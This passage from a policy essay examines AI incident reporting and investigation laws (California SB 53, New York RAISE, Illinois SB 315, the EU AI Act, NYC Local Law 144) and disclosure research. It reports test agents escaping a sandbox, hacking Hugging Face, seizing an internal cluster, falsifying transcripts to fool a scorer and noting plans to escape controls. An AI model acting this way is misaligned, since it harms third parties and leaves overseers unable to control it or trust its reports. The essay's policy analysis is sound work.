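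There is some evidence that rules help. The medical world began requiring trial registration in 2005, and a 2007 US law required companies to report results. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals had reported 47% of the negative trials in line with the FDA, up from 11% for the older drugs, and the exaggeration of the drugs' effect had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. The numbers are small, and other things also changed in those years. For example, the newer trials were about three times as large.

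The remaining gaps can still mislead readers. The FDA's file on vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, had seven trials, two positive and five negative. Only the two positive trials appeared in journals, so a doctor who searched the literature would have found no negative results.

Nobody could do this study for AI incidents, because no authority holds a complete file of investigations, like the FDA's file of 74 trials, to compare with the published ones. That makes it hard to say whether the reports companies publish are typical.

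### Visible redactions and suspicion

Readers may be too trusting when they cannot see a gap, but they respond quite differently when they can. Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues tested this in *Classified or Coverup?* (2016), using the NTSB investigation into the explosion of TWA Flight 800 off New York in 1996, which killed all 230 people on board. The NTSB blamed a fuel tank explosion, but according to a persistent conspiracy theory, the US Navy shot the plane down by accident and the government covered it up.

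The researchers recruited 2,524 people online and had them all read a short, balanced account of the crash. One group then read three official documents that supported the NTSB's explanation. A second group read the same documents with black boxes added over blank space, which looked like redactions but hid nothing. A control group read recipes. Everyone then rated how likely various claims were, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 6, with higher scores indicating stronger belief in a conspiracy.

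The control group, which read recipes, averaged 2.60. People who read the unredacted documents averaged 2.32. Those who read the version with black boxes averaged 2.52, which was not significantly different from the control group. The boxes removed most of the reassuring effect, although both groups had read exactly the same words. People inclined to believe in conspiracies did not react more strongly to the boxes than others did. A second experiment confirmed the main result, and the lack of a stated reason for the redactions did not seem to explain it.

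These differences are modest, and the participants responded reasonably. They could not have known that the boxes were empty, and in the worked example a reader is right to become more suspicious on learning that a company has removed something. But the experiment suggests that honest, visible redactions count against a company even when they are harmless, and that explaining them may not help much.

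Together with the laboratory game result, this means companies have an incentive to narrow an investigation's scope rather than redact its report. A company that blacks out whole sections, as Cruise did, invites suspicion. If it instead leaves the subject out of the scope, there is nothing to black out, and most readers will not notice the omission. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches with the same readers, so the size of the advantage from narrowing the scope is unknown. Redaction summary statements could reduce that advantage if they also covered excluded questions, as Apollo's terms with OpenAI do.

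### Public trust in AI audits

Few researchers have studied how people react to AI audits, and there seems to be no published experiment in which people read an AI incident report under different terms. The existing evidence is mostly polling about principles. In June, the polling company Verasight asked Americans about a rule that would make AI companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). It reported that 89% agreed with the rule, including 90% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans, and that 89% also wanted independent third parties to review those systems.

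Polls about trust give a similar ranking but less lopsided numbers. Fathom (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI governance, surveyed 2,036 people in August and September 2025. Of these, 56% trusted independent experts to govern AI, 50% trusted technology companies and 35% trusted the federal government. Fathom's *AI Governance* describes another wave of its polling, in which the figures were 71% for independent experts, 61% for technology companies, 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. Technology companies did surprisingly well, trailing independent experts by only six points in one wave and ten in the other.

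Brundage and colleagues also cite polling in which Americans preferred independent expert evaluation to company self-assessment, and even to direct government testing. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, an academic survey of 2,000 US adults, found very strong support for monitoring the most powerful systems and then asked which kind of institution should manage them.

Agreeing with a proposal in a poll is easy, so a figure of 89% probably reflects how reasonable the proposal sounds more than how people would read a report. A survey experiment with 3,002 participants came closer to testing that. Participants rewarded firms for having their AI audited, and valued a company's audit of itself less than an external one.

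That is somewhat encouraging, because it gives companies a reason to bring in outsiders. But HireVue's audit and the NTSB's investigation of Uber were both external. If the public gives them about the same credit, a company can get most of the benefit while keeping control of the scope and the text.

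## What the law requires to be reported, investigated and published

Companies have set the terms of most investigations into AI incidents because few laws do. A law can require a company to notify an authority of an incident, to let independent investigators examine it, or to publish an account of it. Politicians and journalists often call all three "reporting", but a company can have one of these duties without the other two.

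As of early December 2026, no US law on AI requires an independent investigation or a public account after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. Some laws require developers to notify an authority, but only about a narrow range of incidents.

### Duties to notify

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of these:

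- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour don't count.

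A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute in one of the ways listed in the law, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. OpenAI took five weeks to publish its main account of the July attack, so a duty to update might be more useful than a tight deadline.

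New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit of whether large developers comply with the law. New York requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it, according to WTOP's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

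The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. They must also submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code calls for an analysis of the root cause, which California does not require.

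| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Independent investigator | What the public gets | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Cal OES; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | None | Anonymised yearly report, from January 2027 | No rule for incident reports, which stay confidential |
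| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State office for AI oversight | None for incidents; one audit | Safety framework, not incident reports | Similar to California's |
| Illinois SB 315, mostly from January 2028 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Emergency management agency and attorney general | None for incidents; yearly audit | Summary and redacted audit report | The state receives the full audit |
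| EU AI Act and code of practice, enforced by the AI Office since August 2026 | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The AI Office may appoint experts to evaluate a model | No incident report | Officials must protect trade secrets |
| New York City Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023 | Use of an automated hiring tool | Audit no more than a year before use | The public, on the employer's website | Independent auditor, usually hired by the employer or vendor | Summary of results | The full audit can stay private |

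SB 53 has a good rule on redactions, but it applies only to the safety frameworks and model reports that developers must publish. A developer must describe the character of what it removed, justify the removal as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so readers don't get even a redacted version.

The anonymised yearly report may not help much either. So few companies train models this large that a detailed description would identify the developer, and Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

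Illinois developers must post a summary and a redacted audit report within 30 days of receiving the audit, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The state receives the full report, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, so an official can compare the redacted and full versions, as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports. But the auditor checks compliance and would not necessarily investigate a particular incident.

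### What OpenAI owed after the July attack

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the deception clause of California's definition could apply. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the attack might meet parts of that clause, but they doubted that it met all of them.

It was unclear at the time whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The outside investigators later found falsified transcripts, which make deception easier to argue. OpenAI's lawyers could still reply that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, which is not obviously part of the company's "controls or monitoring".

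California's AI law also makes an exception for some evaluations. KQED reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the wording supports them, because it excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception and OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, tested hacking.

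The hardest requirement to meet is a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law lists unsupervised cyberattacks, but someone would have to connect this one to possible mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often cannot judge that risk without the information a report is supposed to give them.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. That was sixteen days before the outside report disclosed the falsified records. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

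Snow's answer implies that OpenAI didn't have to file a report, and nobody has said publicly whether it did. KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, but that doesn't establish that it filed anything with Cal OES. A member of the public couldn't find out through a records request because of the exemption. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

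If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August, because OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that the attackers were its own agents. By 4 August it had already published more detail than SB 53 requires. Under the 72-hour limits in New York and Illinois, which were not yet in force, the report would have been due on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first public post. California's first public mention of the incident would have been anonymised and would have come no earlier than January 2027. Hugging Face could also have filed a report, because Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites confidential submissions from anyone.

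The EU's rules probably did not apply either. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* argues that the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and that the duty to report incidents applies to models already on it. This argument is strong for nearly all the agents, because they ran on a research model that OpenAI never released. It would be weaker for the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already selling that model in Europe. The code of practice also expects signatories to manage risks during development, which gives the AI Office some basis for asking questions. If the five-day limit had applied, OpenAI would have had to send the AI Office a report by 25 July, and the public would have received nothing.

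California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, KQED notes, but a developer whose AI did the hacking has no such duty to tell the public.

### Duties to publish

New York City requires publication, although its Local Law 144 concerns hiring software and not incidents. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

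impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish the ratios and a few facts about the data, but it can keep the rest of the audit private. The law sets no ratio at which a tool fails, and the auditor does not have to check whether the tool picks good employees.

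Most employers seem to have posted no audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell a violation from a lawful exemption.

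The city has done little to check compliance. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Few complaints are to be expected, since applicants rarely know that software has rejected them.

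US companies that sell shares to the public also have to disclose matters that a reasonable investor would consider important. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) measured how often AI incidents appear in these companies' filings. It matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 listed companies and searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the twelve months after each incident.

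The companies identified four of the 307 incidents in their filings. In three more cases they mentioned a legal consequence without clearly describing the incident, so an investor could have traced at most seven incidents, or 2.3%. For another 278, the filings contained only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and the language matched both in only 84 of those. The researchers also read all the relevant filings for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found nothing that their search had missed.

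Money and legal trouble seem to have influenced whether companies disclosed an incident more than harm did. The disclosed incidents included a loss of about $304 million at Zillow and one of about $478 million at GM over Cruise. Companies disclosed two of 42 severe incidents and four of 215 limited ones, but with so few disclosed cases, the study could have missed a real difference between the two rates.

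Chincholikar and Chawla do not conclude that the companies broke the law, because many incidents would not matter to an investor. Companies may also have disclosed some of them on their websites, which the study did not search. The result still means that securities law is a poor substitute for an incident-reporting law. Securities law didn't cover OpenAI while the company was privately owned, although Lyn (2026), in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*, reports that by June it had confidentially filed to sell shares.

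*Whose Risks Count?* (November 2026) found more disclosure, but used an easier test. For 1,901 incidents involving companies that file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), it checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk, not the incident itself. When risks were sorted into seven broad domains, 42% of incidents had no matching disclosure. When a mention of any AI harm counted as a match, 26% had none.

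*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, OReilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI risks to existing filings and points to the SEC's rule on cyberattacks. Since 2023, companies have had to report a material attack within four business days. Under a similar rule for AI, reports would reach the public quickly, but whether an incident had to be reported would still depend on investors' losses, and an incident can reveal a lot about safety without costing the company much.

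### Attorneys general as investigators

State attorneys general have come closest to a compulsory investigation of the July attack. In early August, fifteen of them told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls, according to Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI had already erased some of the agents' messages on 6 July, so the demand had a practical purpose. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company by 24 August, as reported by Gold (2026), in *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*. (The 42-state subpoena in Lyn's story came before the attack and concerned matters such as advertising, user data and children.)

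California went furthest. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 1 October. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as claiming that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's agreement with the outside investigators excluded its safeguards, so a court may be the first outside body to examine them in public.

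According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, roughly a third, An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* rightly cautions that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that some may have been trivial. But without the investigation, outsiders would not have known that there were more incidents than OpenAI had disclosed.

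An attorney general is still an awkward substitute for a public investigator. Bonta's complaint is one side's case against OpenAI, and no court has tested it. OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. According to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026), its spokesperson said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort", including independent reports, and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major lab has. If the two sides settle, the public may never see most of the evidence, whereas the NTSB publishes its evidence whether or not anyone sues.

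Bonta's claims rest on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which would come to $200,000 per defendant if a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits, which would matter much more than a penalty of that size.

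### Proposals to widen the duties

Several proposals would lower the threshold for notification. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The extension would cover conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information.

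That definition would clearly have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the posts on the German wiki. It would not have covered the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster, because no third party was involved. OpenAI also wants stronger protections for developers' internal systems, but a duty to protect a system does not require a developer to report that agents have taken it over. Under OpenAI's wording, the company could have chosen whether to disclose the takeover.

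Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener may well be right, because the bill's definition of an incident did not require anyone to have been hurt, but the state would still have had to show an increased risk of critical harm. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits.

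Newsom has since moved towards some of the measures he rejected. In September he asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). That month he also signed laws creating a framework for independent audits and a register of AI auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The agencies worked with a panel of four experts (listed in Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026), and their recommendations came out in mid-November.

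The proposed changes would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any auditor that lost its independence. It would also consider assigning auditors to companies, much as researchers did with polluting factories in Gujarat. At a state senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR gave a reason for doing so, saying that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs.

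Under a California proposal, auditors would have to give regulators their unredacted findings, and Cal OES would investigate after every emergency shutdown the state orders, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Cal OES would become the closest thing California has to a public investigator for AI, but a state-ordered shutdown is a poor trigger. The state did not order a shutdown in July. Hugging Face had ended the break-in, and OpenAI later deactivated the main model itself, so this rule would not have led to an investigation. A duty to investigate would be more useful if it depended on how serious an incident was, regardless of who stopped it.

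None of these recommendations is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December.

The leading developers accepted independent auditors in their White House accord, but no federal law requires them to do so. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act the day after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack. According to Lawfare, the bill would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and build ways to shut down or restrict their models, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. It has not become law. Stopping a model would limit the damage from an incident, but someone would still need to investigate the cause.

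Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators cover test flights as well as commercial ones, and asks whether the AI Office could do something similar within its mandate and budget. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes mandatory reports to an independent outside body, which could be a government agency or a professional association. If that body were a professional association, it would need a law to compel an unwilling company to hand over transcripts. Arnold and Llerena would give authorities that power, since officials often won't know which details they need until after a serious event.

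### Objections and replies

Companies' objection that reports would expose trade secrets is a weak argument against telling a regulator in confidence, which is all that California requires. It is a stronger argument against publication, but a law could keep particular passages confidential instead of whole reports, as SB 53 does for safety frameworks. Publication also allows outside scrutiny that a report held by the state doesn't get. Arnold and Llerena say that outside experts, including employees of rival labs, asked many of the best questions about the July attack because they could discuss it in public.

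The objection about deterrence is harder to answer. Arnold and Llerena note that under a voluntary system, companies that disclose more attract more scrutiny. OpenAI gave Bonta's office the count of more than 80 incidents, and it appeared in the lawsuit, so another company's lawyers might reasonably conclude that it is safer not to count incidents at all.

A mandatory duty would help because every company would have to report, but it could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. SB 53's deadline runs from when the developer *discovers* an incident, so a developer that never looks has nothing to report. Anthropic found its January break-in only because it went back through old transcripts for METR. A reporting law therefore needs minimum requirements for monitoring and record-keeping. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that companies might skip risk assessments or do them badly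 if only an assessment could trigger a report.

Liability makes this worse, because a frank report may help someone sue. Lawmakers could bar the report from damages suits, as they have done with NTSB reports, while leaving the underlying facts available to victims. They could also let companies report less serious incidents in anonymous totals, as Arnold and Llerena suggest. Anonymity would make companies more willing to report, but outsiders could no longer check whether a company's public account was complete.

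Arnold and Llerena think states will often lack the resources and expertise to deal with national security risks, and want them to pass reports on to the federal government. SB 53 allows this, but some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of their internal models. Hiring private auditors would add expertise, but the industry group TechNet told Illinois legislators that private firms would be making "highly subjective" judgements. That description is fair because the field has no settled methods, but it is also a reason to publish the auditors' reasoning. The redacted reports in Illinois may include some of it.

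A lower threshold could also overwhelm a small office with minor reports. A company with 80 losses of control might have to file 80 reports, and officials would learn little from most of them. Arnold and Llerena propose starting with a brief notice, asking for details only when needed, and using periodic reports for less urgent cases. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats sorting incident reports as one of the early choices that will affect how well SB 53 works. Someone with technical knowledge would have to read the notices and decide which ones to pursue. New York City's experience suggests that if nobody does, companies will soon learn they can ignore the law.
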